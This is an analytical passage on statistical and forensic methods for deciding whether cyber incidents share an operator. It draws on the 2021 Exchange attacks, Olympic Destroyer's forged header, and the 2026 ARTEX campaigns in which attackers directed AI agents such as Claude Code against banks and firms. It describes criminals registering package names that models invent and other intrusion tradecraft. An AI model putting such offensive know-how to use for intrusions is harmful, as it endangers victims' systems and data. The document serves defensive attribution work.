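Missing information makes the problem worse. *Self-exciting point processes with spatial covariates* (2017) describes a serious flaw in earlier crime models. Unless analysts estimate fixed local risks and the effect of recent crimes together, they will mistake one for the other. Even then, some confusion remains if they have not measured every local risk. Suppose 30 hospitals use the same vulnerable appointment system and nobody has noticed. Attackers find the hospitals one after another over a month, and in the model, each break-in seems to have triggered the next.

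The most useful additional data are often about events other than the incidents, such as the dates when flaws became public, tools appeared and newspapers described an attack. Analysts also need a comparison group. If incidents rise among hospitals that use a particular appointment system but not among similar hospitals without it, the system is the likely cause.

It also matters whether outsiders could have known about the earlier incidents, because strangers can imitate a theft that was in the newspapers. If break-ins keep following earlier ones that the victims kept secret, ordinary imitation can't explain them, but a shared flaw or private contact between attackers could.

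### The Exchange attacks of 2021

On 2 March 2021 Microsoft released emergency patches for Exchange, its email server software. The patches closed four flaws that, used together, let an attacker take over any reachable server without a password. Microsoft at first named only one attacker, the state-backed group Hafnium, according to ITPro's *Microsoft Exchange servers targeted by 'at least ten hacker groups'*.

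Nine days after the patches, *Exchange servers under siege from at least 10 APT groups* (2021), a report by the security company ESET, counted more than ten advanced persistent threat groups (skilled, patient attackers who often work for states) using the same flaws, and more than 5,000 affected servers. According to ITPro, the servers were in over 115 countries. Anyone who had attributed the whole wave to Hafnium because the attacks came at the same time and used the same flaws had made a false merge.

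For groups that began attacking after 2 March, the patch itself may be the common cause. Programmers can locate the flaw by comparing the old software with the new to see what Microsoft changed. Packet Storm's *Vexing Mystery Surrounds 0 Day Attacks On Exchange Servers* reports that ESET saw two groups, Tonto and Mikroceen, attacking a day after the patches. They could have moved that fast without anyone telling them about the flaw in advance.

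The earlier attacks are much harder to explain, because the attackers had no patch to study. ESET believed that three groups, Tick, LuckyMouse and Calypso, probably had a working attack before the patches existed, and LuckyMouse had one at least a day before, according to e-ChannelNews. The security company FireEye had also seen three clusters of activity since January. Packet Storm notes that these could be some of ESET's groups under other names, because each company uses its own labels. It is therefore uncertain how many operators had the attack early.

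If three groups found the flaws separately, and each was equally likely to begin on any day of the year, the chance that all three would begin within the same seven days is about 0.1%. Separate discovery is therefore a poor explanation if the starts really were that close. FireEye's January activity weakens this argument because it may mean that the starts were spread over two months.

Even if the groups' attacks started very close together, there would be several possible explanations. A seller might have supplied all the groups, or someone might have leaked the flaws while Microsoft was preparing the patch. The groups might have shared the attack among themselves, or taken orders from the same office. All of these would lead to nearly simultaneous attacks, so timing can't be used to tell them apart. According to e-ChannelNews, several groups sometimes targeted the same organisation. This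 counts somewhat against a single planner, who would have had little reason to duplicate the work.

### Regular gaps

Since bunching has so many ordinary causes, analysts should look for timing that independent misusers would be unlikely to produce, such as incident counts that vary too little. Suppose the weekly payroll frauds still averaged 10 but had a variance of only 3. The dispersion statistic would be 19 × 0.3 = 5.7, and the chance of a value that low is between 0.1% and 0.2% if the frauds are independent and the rate is constant. If the rate changed, independent frauds would be even less likely to produce such a low value, because changes in the rate add variance.

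Strangers with regular habits don't easily produce such evenness either. If 40 thieves each strike exactly once every four weeks, on unrelated schedules, the weekly totals will have a variance of about 8. For the variance to fall to 3, the thieves would have to strike in weeks when fewer of the others do.

If incidents are independent and occur at a constant average rate, the standard deviation of the gaps between them equals the mean gap, so incidents that average six hours apart will often be one hour or twelve hours apart. If nearly all the gaps are within a few minutes of six hours, someone is probably using a timer.

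But attacks can be evenly spaced without a common planner. Two strangers may have installed the same software and left its six-hour delay unchanged. Their attacks would then be the same interval apart but start at unrelated times, such as 1:10 and 7:10 for one thief and 3:45 and 9:45 for the other. Thieves who depend on a daily allowance from the same AI provider could even start at the same time, because all their allowances renew at midnight.

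The agency's own processing can make incidents look regular. If its staff can process only ten reports a week, a chart by date of entry will show ten frauds a week whatever the thieves are doing, which is another reason to use the date of first activity. A planner who knows about these tests can also easily add random delays, so the absence of regular gaps is very weak evidence against coordination.

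### Hand-offs between incidents

If one operator has limited staff or computing power, a new attack may begin when an old one ends. Suppose four incidents begin on an average day, at random times. The chance that at least one begins within an hour of any given moment is 1 − e^(−4/24), or about 15%. Of 40 incidents with known end times, about six should then have another starting within an hour of the end. If 20 do, the probability of so many by chance is less than one in a million. (Investigators of fake accounts compare posting times between pairs of accounts in a similar way.)

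That calculation assumes that attackers are equally active at all hours, which is rarely true. If many of them work office hours in the same time zone, many incidents will start and end in the same part of the day. Analysts can allow for this by shuffling the records. They keep each incident's times of day and length, reassign it at random to another date of the same weekday, and count the hand-offs again. After a thousand shuffles, they can see how many hand-offs the daily routine produces without any link between particular incidents. If the original count is well above nearly all the shuffled counts, it needs further explanation.

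One attack may start soon after another ends because unconnected attackers share a supplier with limited capacity, such as a criminal service that rents out one set of hijacked computers to one customer at a time. Sales of stolen access can produce the same pattern, since a buyer often uses a password soon after the thief has finished with it. The timing is more suggestive of coordination when the second attacker uses something that the first had only just learned and had not offered for sale. Even then, most of the evidence comes from what was passed on rather than how quickly.

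### What happens after a shutdown

Investigators can sometimes intervene to test whether incidents share a source. Suppose an AI provider closes an account that its logs tie to five incidents, and 60 other incidents that quarter used similar methods but have no known link to the account. If incidents of that kind then stop, the account may have been behind the 60 as well.

The silence after a shutdown is stronger evidence if incidents were frequent before it. With 60 incidents in 90 days at a constant rate, the probability of three days without one is about 14%, and of a week without one about 1%. Overdispersion makes silence more common. In the payroll example, the probability of a week with no frauds is about 0.005% at a constant rate of ten a week, but about 0.4% under the negative binomial distribution. It is safer to check the record for how often incidents paused for that long before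 the shutdown.

Another event on the same day may also explain why the incidents stopped. An outage of a popular AI model would stop everyone who relied on it, so analysts should check the provider's service records and whether other criminals using the same model carried on. If they did, an outage is unlikely to be the reason. A public holiday should also reduce unrelated crime from the same region, and may have caused a similar dip the year before. If the software maker released a patch that morning, analysts should compare targets that installed it with targets that didn't. News of an arrest can also frighten unconnected criminals into stopping, which is a reason to keep a shutdown quiet for a few days.

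Closing an account sometimes stops the reports of incidents but not the incidents. If the agency had been learning about the incidents from the account's logs, it loses that source when the account is closed. Reports from victims are a better measure, although they arrive later.

Even if the shutdown did stop the incidents, the account may have belonged to a reseller whose customers all lost service together. Analysts would then know that the incidents all depended on the same account, but not that one operator chose the targets. The timing of the recovery can help distinguish the two cases. A reseller's customers have to find their own replacements, so they should return at different times, and some will give up. A single operator who sets up a new account can restart everything within the hour. But if the reseller reopens under another name, its customers may also return together.

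Repeating the shutdown would give stronger evidence. If investigators have found six suspicious accounts, they can close them one at a time on randomly chosen days, and write down beforehand which incidents they expect to stop. An outage or holiday is unlikely to coincide with all six dates. But the remaining accounts stay open for days or weeks during the test, and no agency should accept that if the targets are hospitals. The method can also fail against a well-prepared planner, who may have spare accounts ready and lose only a few minutes. Incidents that continue after a shutdown are therefore only weak evidence of more than one operator.

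## What similar methods and similar text can show

When investigators can't test a link by closing an account, they can compare how the attackers worked. Detectives have long done this with burglaries that left no fingerprints or DNA, such as two break-ins through a forced back door. Porter (2014), in *A Statistical Approach to Crime Linkage*, turned this comparison into a calculation and tested it on police records of burglaries in Baltimore County.

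### Linking two incidents

Porter's measure is the likelihood ratio, which he calls a Bayes factor:

likelihood ratio = P(similarity | same offender) / P(similarity | different offenders)

The numerator is large when offenders repeat themselves, and the denominator is large when many offenders do the same thing. In Porter's example, half of all burglaries involve force. Two unconnected burglaries will both involve force 25% of the time, so such a pair is not surprising.

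Suppose an operator who has done something once does it again out of habit with probability r, and otherwise chooses afresh. Let m be the share of unconnected attackers who do the same thing. If the first of two incidents has the feature, the second has it with probability r + (1 − r)m under a single operator and m under two unconnected ones. The likelihood ratio is therefore

[r + (1 − r)m] / m = r/m + (1 − r)

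If r = 0.6 and half of the intruders in the minister's file got in with a stolen login, two incidents that share this feature have a ratio of only 1.6. But suppose both intruders also created a hidden administrator account with the same 16-character password. If one unconnected attacker in 1,000 would have used that password, perhaps because it appears in an old hacking guide, the ratio is 600.

A mismatch is much weaker evidence. If the second intruder chose a different password, the ratio is 1 − r, or 0.4, however rare the first password was. Operators often change their methods, so a different method only slightly favors separate operators.

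If the two features are independent, their ratios multiply to 960. The probability that two incidents are linked also depends on what share of all pairs have a common operator. The minister's 360 incidents form 64,620 pairs. If one operator carried out ten of the incidents and the rest are unconnected, only 45 pairs have a common operator, so the prior odds for any given pair are about 1 to 1,435. A ratio of 960 raises the probability of a link to only 40%.

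Whether 40% is enough depends on how much harm each kind of error would do. Porter recommends multiplying the prior odds against a link by the harm of a false link, dividing by the harm of a missed one, and declaring a link when the ratio exceeds the result. If a missed link is ten times as harmful as a false one, the threshold here is about 144. The ratio exceeds that, so the agency should treat the pair as linked.

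Porter's simplest model found 82% of the true links between burglaries but also wrongly linked 5% of the unconnected pairs. At those rates, the agency would find 37 of its 45 true links along with more than 3,200 false ones, so only about one in 88 of the links it found would be right. The method works better for deciding which incidents to read next. When Porter started from some of a burglar's crimes, a ranked list of 50 incidents included 77% to 89% of the others.

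The method assumes that offenders act consistently, that they differ from one another, and that police records of their actions are accurate. Porter expects offenders to differ because people have different experiences and personalities. AI weakens that assumption. If unconnected attackers leave their planning, coding and writing to the same language model, much of what they do will reflect the model's habits instead of their own.

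### How alike a model's answers are

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) measured this similarity for requests that have no single right answer, such as "Write a metaphor about time". They gave 100 such requests to each of 25 models, 50 times each. They converted every answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and scored pairs of answers for similarity, with 1 as the closest match. In 79% of cases, a model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models were nearly as close, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82. Two models from the Qwen family wrote the same motto for a social media page, word for word.

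Random pairs of answers scored only 0.1 to 0.2, but most of those pairs were answers to different requests, so they had little reason to be similar. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that the random pairs are not a matched baseline. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) used a stricter baseline, pairs of answers to the same request that expressed different ideas. Between 20% and 32% of those pairs scored above 0.8, compared with about 61% of all same-request pairs in one of Jiang and colleagues' tests. The models repeat themselves, but much of the similarity comes from answering the same question.

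An investigator can also easily choose the wrong baseline. Two emails that ask a payroll clerk to change an employee's bank details will resemble each other more than either resembles ordinary business email, whoever wrote them. The right comparison is with other emails that make the same request, preferably from senders known to be unconnected.

Even that baseline needs updating as more people use AI. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers for comparison, but didn't use the submissions because they suspected that language models had written most of them. A collection of fraud emails from 2020 would underestimate how similar unconnected criminals' emails are now.

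The wording of a request also affects how similar the answers are. In Schaeffer and colleagues' own test of 15 models, 80.5% of the metaphors about time involved a river. Across 12 topics, the most common idea made up 48% of the answers they could classify, but only about 35% when the request told the model to be a poet who avoids clichés or to avoid what most models would write. Strangers who phrase their requests differently should therefore get less similar results than these experiments suggest. Strangers who use the same attack software may get results as similar as those in the experiments, because the software can send the same instructions for all of them.

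### Shared mistakes

Shared mistakes look like better evidence than shared style, because two people seem unlikely to invent the same wrong name. Programmers often build on packages, ready-made code they download by name, and language models sometimes refer to packages that don't exist. If scripts from two break-ins try to install the same nonexistent package, an analyst could easily conclude that one person wrote both.

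But models can produce the same made-up package name repeatedly. Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2025), in *We Have a Package for You!*, generated 576,000 code samples with 16 models and found 205,474 different made-up names. They then took 500 requests that had produced a made-up name and repeated each one ten times. In 43% of cases the name came back all ten times, and in 39% it never came back. Strangers who ask the same model for the same thing could therefore easily get the same mistake.

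Of the invented names, 81% came from only one model each, so a shared invented name is fairly good evidence that two attackers used the same model. But different models sometimes invent the same name. Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, gave the same kinds of programming requests to five newer models, which invented 2,282 different names. All five models invented 104 of those names, and more than half of the 104 were one character away from the name of a real package. One of these shared names may not even show which model an attacker used.

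Criminals can exploit these mistakes by registering the invented names and waiting for programmers to install whatever they put there. Two criminals who use the same models to look for such names will tend to find many of the same ones. Their lists would then look like a shared plan, even though neither knows the other exists.

### The example with measured match rates

The hidden account's password had a ratio of 600 because we assumed that an unconnected attacker had only one chance in 1,000 of choosing it. *Vibe Password Generation*, a test by the security company Irregular, provides measurements that could replace that assumption. Irregular gave several models the prompt "Please generate a password" 50 times each, in separate conversations. Claude Opus 4.6 produced the same 16-character password 18 times.

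In Irregular's list of 50 passwords from Claude Opus 4.6, 156 of the 1,225 possible pairs (12.7%) match exactly. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 usually suggested several passwords at once, and the first suggestions contain one matching pair. Google's Gemini 3 Flash never repeated a password exactly. If an operator still reuses a password 60% of the time, the ratios are as follows.

| Where unconnected attackers get their passwords | Chance of a match (m) | Likelihood ratio |
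|---|---|---|
| Original assumption | 0.1% | 600 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.08% | Roughly 700, from a single match |
| Claude Opus 4.6, any matching password | 12.7% | 5.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, its most common password | 36% | 2.1 |

For users of Claude Opus 4.6, the ratio falls from 600 to about 2 if the match is on the most common password. The combined ratio, which includes the stolen logins, is then 3.3 instead of 960, and the probability that one operator carried out both incidents is about 0.2% instead of 40%. For users of GPT-5.2, the evidence hardly changes, although one match is too few for a reliable estimate. Analysts therefore can't apply the same discount to every AI model and have to measure the match rate for the one the attackers probably used.

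The table assumes that all the unconnected attackers got their passwords from the same model. If only a fifth of them did, an unconnected attacker would have a 7.2% chance of using the most common password, and the ratio would be about 10. Part of that ratio would come from the choice of model rather than the password, because an operator is more likely than a stranger to use the same model twice. If 72 of the 360 incidents involved unconnected people who got their passwords from that model, about 26 victims would have a hidden account with the same 16-character password, which would still look alarming.

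Real attackers' passwords may match less often than this. AI agents can run programs that produce properly random passwords, and some of the agents Irregular tested usually did. But an agent using Claude Opus 4.6 invented the password itself when asked to "suggest" one instead of "generate" one. If an operator asks the model for a new password for each victim, r is zero and the ratio is exactly 1, so a shared password provides no evidence about whether one operator or several were involved.

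Multiplying ratios also becomes much less safe. Suppose a quarter of unconnected attackers use a certain model, and that everyone who uses it ends up with the same file names, code comments, order of steps, ransom note and password. If an operator always uses that model, each of these five features has a ratio of 4, and multiplying them gives 1,024. But the correct ratio is 4, because the five features together show only that both attacks used the model.

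Claude's passwords show how badly an assumption of independence can fail. Irregular treated each character position separately and estimated that the passwords were about as hard to guess as the outcome of 27 coin tosses, which would make exact matches very rare. But one pair in eight matched, because once a password starts in the usual way, the rest tends to follow the usual pattern.

### Similarity that someone planted

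In 2018, malware called Olympic Destroyer struck the Winter Olympics in Pyeongchang, South Korea. It also hit a French IT company, a supplier of software to ski resorts, and two hotels. *The devil's in the Rich header*, an analysis on the security company Kaspersky's site Securelist, reports that other companies had seen similarities between the malware and the work of Chinese groups and Lazarus, a group linked to North Korea.

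One similarity was that the malware destroyed files by overwriting them with zeros in blocks of 4,096 bytes, as did earlier malware from Bluenoroff, a part of Lazarus. But Bluenoroff's version also renamed and deleted each file, and Securelist called the resemblance only a weak link.

The other similarity looked far stronger. A Windows program can contain a Rich header, a record of the tools its developers used to build it. The header in Olympic Destroyer's file-wiping program was identical to one in the Bluenoroff malware. Security Affairs quotes Kaspersky as finding "zero overlap" with any other file it knew, harmless or malicious, so the match came close to proof if judged only by its rarity.

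Kaspersky's researchers doubted that Lazarus was responsible because the apparent motive and some of the methods didn't fit the group. According to IT-Online, they checked the header by hand and found that it didn't match the program's code. Someone had copied the header from Lazarus's malware to mislead investigators. Dark Reading's *Olympic Destroyer's 'False Flag' Changes the Game* credits the discovery to Igor Soumenkov of Kaspersky.

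The chance that an unconnected attacker's malware has the same header, m, must include the chance that the attacker put it there on purpose, which the original reasoning left out. If one in 100 other attackers would have copied the header, m is at least 1% and the likelihood ratio can't be much above 60 (with r = 0.6), even if nobody would produce the same header by accident. To be strong evidence of a connection, a feature therefore has to be hard to copy as well as rare. A header isn't hard to copy if researchers and criminals can both obtain the malware that contains it.

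Once Kaspersky knew that the header was forged, the match became evidence that Lazarus was not responsible, because Lazarus had little reason to forge its own header. Lazarus could have planted the forgery as a double bluff, but it would have had to rely on investigators noticing that the header was fake.

It was harder to work out who was responsible. Kaspersky noted in *The Olympic False Flag* that the attackers had used the privacy service NordVPN and the hosting company MonoVM, as the Russian-speaking group Sofacy had before. But anyone can buy those services, including someone who wants to look like Sofacy, and Kaspersky still considered the attribution an open question. Cisco Talos, another security company's research arm, noted that two groups can also have similar code because both took it from the same source.

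Kaspersky found the forgery because the attackers had copied one feature but left others that contradicted it. Analysts can check other evidence for the same kind of inconsistency. If an intruder's messages suggest a native speaker of Korean, for instance, the code comments and file names should be consistent with that. A careful forger could make them all match, but analysts should explain any contradiction before treating the similarity as a signature.

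### Features that strangers are unlikely to share

A mistake in an operator's own setup is better evidence than one the model makes for everybody. For example, the clock on the operator's server might be 17 minutes slow, which puts the wrong time on every stolen file. Or a set of fraud emails might contain an instruction that the operator wrote for the model and forgot to remove.

When it isn't clear whether a mistake came from the operator or the model, analysts can ask the likely models to do the same job 1,000 times, varying the wording of the instructions. If the mistake never appears, they can be 95% confident that its rate for similar requests is below about 0.3%. With r = 0.6, the likelihood ratio for a match is then at least 200, ignoring forgery. The test can still mislead if the attackers worded their requests in a way the analysts didn't try.

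Private tools are also strong evidence of a link while they remain private. If two victims have the same unpublished program on their servers, the attackers probably had some connection, although one may have sold the program to the other. The evidence weakens as soon as somebody leaks the program or a security company publishes a sample. Widely copied attack software is hardly evidence of a link by itself.

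Perhaps the most useful evidence is an attacker applying a lesson from an earlier incident before anyone has published it. Suppose an intruder at a payroll company tries to add a fictitious employee. The software rejects 13 attempts, but the 14th succeeds because the intruder enters a start date in the previous month. Two days later, an intruder at a second company with the same software uses a backdated start date on the first attempt. Neither company has told anyone outside what happened.

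If 90% of intruders who knew the trick would use it immediately, and 5% of those who didn't know it would do the same by chance, immediate use is 18 times as likely from an intruder who knew it. A shared model doesn't explain the coincidence very well. It can give both intruders the same knowledge at the start, but it normally can't use information from one user's session in another's. And if the model had readily suggested the trick, the first intruder probably wouldn't have needed 14 attempts.

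Analysts still have to rule out other ways the second intruder could have learned the trick. The software's manual might recommend an earlier start date for late entries. The attack software might pool what its users learn. The second intruder might have broken into the first company's email and read its report on the incident. Comparing the second intruder with others helps rule out some of these explanations. If other intruders attacked the same payroll software that week and still failed a dozen times, the trick was probably not common knowledge.

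Several tricks are better evidence than one only if they don't have the same explanation. Three independent tricks with a likelihood ratio of 18 each would have a combined ratio of 5,832, but the combined ratio would be much lower if all three came from the same manual.

Even a strong result of this kind shows only that information passed between the incidents, perhaps through a chat group or a sale. A single operator becomes more likely if lessons from each incident keep reaching the others within hours, and the incidents seem to have nothing else in common. Independent criminals would probably share less, because those who sell or trade information usually have reasons to hold some of it back.

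Strangers can copy a method once it is public, but they don't always. Churilov's list of names that all five models invent was accidentally public for six months, during which criminals could have registered them. In the main comparison, nobody registered any of 87 names on the list, while 2 of 101 similar names that had never been public were registered. The comparison was too small to detect an increase smaller than from about 1% to 10%. Still, it suggests that a published method can go unused for a while, so an attacker who uses one the morning after it is published may have learned it some other way.

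To use this kind of evidence, an agency needs to know what the intruders tried and in what order, including the failed attempts, which victims often don't record. It also needs to know when the victim first disclosed each detail, even in a private report to customers or insurers. Police often withhold a few details of a crime so that they can recognise someone who was there, and an agency could do the same with a trick that defenders don't need to know about. If other companies need a warning about the trick, the agency should publish it and record the time, so that analysts know which later incidents could be the work of strangers who copied it.

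## What shared tools and infrastructure can show

To carry out an intrusion, someone has to rent or hijack a server, install software on it and send commands from it. Each step can leave a trace that turns up again at another victim. These traces are often better evidence of a link between incidents than a shared style is, because a language model can give two strangers the same password but can't give them the same server.

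### Following a trace

Analysts often organise such traces with the Diamond Model, which Caltagirone, Pendergast and Betz set out in *The Diamond Model of Intrusion Analysis* (2013). In the model, every step of an intrusion involves an adversary using a capability (such as malware) over some infrastructure (such as a server) against a victim. These four parts form the corners of a diamond, and analysts can follow the lines between them from a known part to an unknown one.

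Suppose a hospital finds malware on one of its computers. The malware contains the address of a controller, and network records show that 30 other machines have contacted that address. Their owners are probably victims too, and one of them may have kept logs that lead to a second controller. Analysts call each step from one piece of evidence to the next a pivot. They usually identify the adversary last. The Diamond Model of intrusion analysis distinguishes the operator who carries out an intrusion from the customer who wanted it done, since two operators can work for the same customer without sharing any equipment.

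Black Lotus Labs, the research team of the telecoms company Lumen, used pivots to trace malware that had hijacked more than 3,400 servers to mine cryptocurrency. According to Tom's Hardware's *Cryptomining malware used poetry to infect more than 3,400 servers, researchers say* (2026), the first 900 victims were linked mainly by contact with a Russian mining service, which is weak evidence by itself because any miner can use the service. But the malware also read a poem on the code-sharing site GitHub and converted four of its words into the address of the current controller. Someone had changed the poem 11 times, so its versions led to 12 controllers that might otherwise have looked like the servers of 12 attackers.

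The poem is good evidence because only a person with access to the GitHub account could edit it. Most pivots are less reliable, and the chance of error grows with each one. If each pivot has a 90% chance of leading to the same operator's property, a chain of four has only about a 66% chance of ending with the operator it started from.

### Provisional groups

To limit this drift, intelligence teams keep new clusters of activity separate until they have strong reasons to combine them. Mandiant, a security company that Google owns, gives each new cluster a number and the prefix UNC, for "uncategorised". In December 2020 it used the label UNC2452 for the intruders who tampered with SolarWinds, a widely used network-management product. Mandiant did not merge UNC2452 into APT29, a Russian espionage group, until April 2022, a year after the American government publicly blamed Russia's foreign intelligence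 service for the intrusion.

Microsoft uses the prefix "Storm-" followed by a number in much the same way. Its older prefix was "DEV-". Microsoft's list of names shows that the North Korean group it now calls Pearl Sleet was once DEV-0215.

One reason to be cautious about merging clusters is that a wrong merge makes the next one easier. If an analyst adds a bank thief's intrusions to an espionage group's file, the group seems to use the thief's servers and tools, so other thieves with similar habits start to match the file too. Keeping clusters apart avoids this but leads to more false splits, so five UNC numbers may stand for five operators or for one. CrowdStrike (2025) counted more than 265 named adversaries and more than 150 activity clusters. Adding the two would not give the number of hacking groups, because some clusters may belong to adversaries already named.

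### How exclusive a link is

A shared item is stronger evidence of a single operator when fewer unconnected attackers could also have it. The formula from the comparison of methods applies here too. The table assumes that an operator reuses each item 60% of the time. The percentages for unconnected attackers are guesses meant only to give a sense of scale.

| Shared item | Unconnected attackers who would have it | Likelihood ratio | How it can mislead |
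|---|---|---|---|
| Private controller | 0.01% | About 6,000 | Another group takes it over |
| Payment account | 0.1% | About 600 | It belongs to a money launderer with many clients |
| Registration details | 1% | About 60 | They are false, or name an intermediary |
| Rented hosting | 5% | About 12 | The company has many criminal customers |
| Public tool | 30% | 2.4 | Anyone can download it |

Even a private command-and-control server can have more than one user. Microsoft's *Threat actors* describes how Secret Blizzard, a Russian espionage group, took over servers and backdoors belonging to Storm-0156, a group based in Pakistan, and used them to spy on the Afghan government and Indian Army targets. An analyst who linked incidents through those servers without knowing about the takeover would have attributed the Russian group's spying to the Pakistani group.

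Payments can help link incidents because thieves eventually want the money somewhere they can reach it. In the mining case, hijacked machines that earned coins for the same account would be much stronger evidence of a link than machines that used the same mining service. But if the payment trail ends at a launderer, investigators have found only a supplier, who may serve many unrelated thieves.

Registration details are the names, email addresses and phone numbers that people give when they register a website or a block of internet addresses. Criminals can invent them, and many records name only an intermediary company. The internet-scanning company Censys found about 134,000 industrial control systems (computers that run machinery) exposed to the internet in early 2026. Help Net Security's *The internet’s attack surface moves at very different speeds* (2026) explains that roughly 70% were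 on consumer and mobile networks, where the records identify the carrier instead of whoever runs the machine. Verizon's cellular network alone carried 10% of all the exposed systems, or about 13,000.

Shared rented hosting is even weaker evidence of a single campaign. PROSPERO, the network behind most of the Ivanti sessions, has links to another network called Proton66, and The Hacker News lists five families of malware that Proton66 has distributed. They include programs for Windows and for Android phones, so a shared address there may mean only that two criminals used the same hosting provider. If a server was used to attack one victim in March and another in June, the hosting company may have rented it to someone else in between.

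### When the link leads to a supplier

In 2013 FireEye compared 11 espionage campaigns that had seemed unrelated because they hit different industries. The attackers had used some of the same malware and code, programs with identical build times, and the same digital certificates (electronic signatures used to verify where a program came from). Unconnected attackers would rarely share all of these, and FireEye's report, *Supply Chain Analysis*, argued that the likely connection was a "digital quartermaster", a central supplier that built and maintained tools for several groups.

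The same evidence would also fit one organisation that ran all 11 campaigns, or groups that passed tools to one another. To tell these explanations apart, analysts have to look at what a quartermaster does not supply. If the campaigns differ in their controllers, their working hours, the kinds of document stolen and the mistakes made once inside, several operators probably drew on one store of tools. A shared customer could still be coordinating those operators by telling them whom to attack, and analysts could not detect that from the tools.

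Criminal suppliers work on a larger scale. LabHost charged an average of $249 a month for a kit to build fake bank websites. When police shut it down in April 2024, Europol said it had about 10,000 users and at least 40,000 phishing domains. Grouping those sites by their software would have attributed them all to one fraudster, when they belonged to thousands of customers with about four sites each.

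Reports sometimes confuse a supplier with one of its customers. CovertNetwork-1658 is a network of hijacked devices that guesses passwords on a large scale. Security Magazine's *Chinese threat actor exploits credentials from password spray attacks* reports Microsoft's finding that multiple Chinese groups, including Storm-0940, use the passwords it obtains. Yet Infosecurity Magazine (2026) gives CovertNetwork-1658 as another name for Storm-0940. A reader who accepted this would blame Storm-0940 for other groups' break-ins that began with the network's passwords.

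Groups can also hand over a victim. Researchers at the security company Trend Micro found that Salt Typhoon, a Chinese group, had broken into organisations and then passed access to them to another group, Flax Typhoon. They wrote that the result looked like a single campaign "at first sight", according to a press report reposted on SoylentNews. These cases involved coordination between separate operators.

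### ARTEX and the three October campaigns

All these difficulties came up in the late-2026 attacks that used ARTEX. A Chinese security engineer known as Autumn-27 published the framework on GitHub in July for authorised testing. ARTEX has no language model of its own, so the operator connects one, such as DeepSeek, GPT or Claude, and types in a goal. One model breaks the goal into objectives, planner and worker agents pursue them, and a reporter agent reports the results of each stage to the operator (Infosecurity Magazine, 2026).

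The engineer withdrew the code on 8 October, a day after CrowdStrike published its findings on the attacks against South Korean banks. *FBI warns cybercriminals are using AI to hack companies* (Phillips, 2026) quotes a notice that there would be no further public versions or maintenance. By then the project had more than 12,000 forks (copies in other GitHub users' accounts), according to a count by the software company Datadog in Freedom Bunker's *Chinese-Built AI Hacking Machine Lets Any Idiot Infiltrate Systems* (2026). In November a Chinese company, ThreatBook, claimed ownership of ARTEX and began selling a commercial edition. Microsoft does not link ThreatBook to the attacks, according to Help Net Security's *Chinese and North Korean state hackers add ARTEX AI framework* (2026).

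The withdrawal was an accidental version of the shutdown test. If the attackers had depended on the engineer, they should have had trouble after 8 October, but a large password-guessing operation started on 10 October and a new espionage campaign on 17 October. The attackers could run the software the engineer had supplied without his help.

CrowdStrike's *Counter Adversary Operations* page attributes the South Korean bank campaign to an "unknown threat actor". The company gathered its evidence by pivoting from one internet address to another. It traced the attacks it examined to the first address, where it found a copy of ARTEX and a folder that the attacker had left open. A file in that folder contained a second address, in Hong Kong. The server there held more open folders, with ARTEX settings and records of the attacker's sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent.

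In those sessions, someone asked where thieves sell stolen Korean data and requested a résumé for a 26-year-old security researcher from Guangdong. CrowdStrike thought the personal details probably belonged to the attacker. When Reuters called a phone number from the report, the man who answered said he knew nothing about the matter, according to The Business Times' *China-based suspect in South Korea bank hacks used AI, Claude tools* (2026).

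The address and the files are much stronger evidence that particular intrusions are linked than of who carried them out. CrowdStrike had only moderate confidence that the attacker was a Chinese speaker motivated by money. It based that partly on the Chinese-language prompts, which are reasonable evidence of language, and partly on the use of a Chinese tool, which is weak evidence when thousands of people have a copy.

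It is also unclear how many of the bank attacks this person carried out. By early October, at least nine banks had disclosed attacks or been named as targets in local reports. CrowdStrike described compromised systems at two, and The Korea Times' *Chinese-speaking hacker possibly linked to AI-driven attacks on S. Korean banks* (2026) says that the full extent of the breaches remained unconfirmed. The FBI's later figure of about 67,000 people with stolen data doesn't show how many banks this person attacked. Shinhan Bank, Yegaram Savings Bank and Kookmin Bank reported about 65,000 between them, so the FBI was probably adding up figures from different banks. If the seven hacking suspects whom South Korean police arrested had any part in the bank thefts, this person may have had partners or competitors.

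ConnectWise sells software to firms that manage other companies' computers. Customers of its Cloud Backup service had given the service access to their Microsoft 365 accounts. An attacker stole the service's own credentials and used them to try to sign in to more than 2,250 customers' systems. Microsoft attributed the attack to Storm-0940, a group it describes as aligned with the Chinese state. Storm-0940 had used ARTEX since as early as September. A spokesperson for the Chinese embassy in Washington rejected the accusation (Singh, 2026, *Chinese-linked hackers use AI to compromise firms globally*).

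The sign-in attempts are strongly linked to one another, whoever made them, because they all required the credentials from ConnectWise. A thief could have sold copies of those credentials, but the buyers would then probably have targeted different customers in different ways.

Microsoft also blamed Storm-0940 for trying to guess the passwords to 327 accounts at eight organisations between 10 and 14 October. More than 151,000 logins failed, about 460 per account, and none succeeded. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Warns That China-Linked Hackers Unleash AI-Powered Cyberattacks on US Supply Chains* (2026) reports that Microsoft connected this to the ConnectWise activity through indicators it found during the investigation. The strength of that link depends on what the indicators were. A server that only Storm-0940 used would be strong evidence, but an address in a hijacked network would be much weaker,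 since Storm-0940 has relied before on a network that serves several groups.

Reports already disagree on the number of victims. The Vanguard USA's *Microsoft ties Storm-0940 and ARTEX AI to ConnectWise attack* (2026) quotes Microsoft as saying the attackers tried to sign in to the 2,250 systems, and notes that most of the targeting failed. Infosecurity Magazine's account of the FBI notice says the attack enabled access to all of them, but Soha's *FBI cảnh báo tin tặc lợi dụng công cụ AI ARTEX* (2026) describes the same passage as attempted logins. An incident list should record the 2,250 as attempts until the individual customers have checked whether the logins succeeded.

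The Vapor Panda attacks are the clearest case of one campaign. A single ARTEX controller directed attacks on more than 200 organisations in at least 14 countries over 11 days from 17 October. Help Net Security reports that CrowdStrike confirmed activity after break-ins at nine of these organisations, where the group installed a backdoor called BloodAlchemy. CrowdStrike also saw the group guessing passwords at at least 12 others.

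Transcripts that CrowdStrike recovered suggest that the shared console did not have several users with separate aims, although it could have. In them, an operator stepped in at decision points with instructions in Chinese. Somebody had also kept material for years and knew which target it fitted. Against a Greek government body, the operator gave the agents a copy of its mail directory from 2022, with login keys that probably still worked, and another key that the operator said came from an email leak in May 2024.
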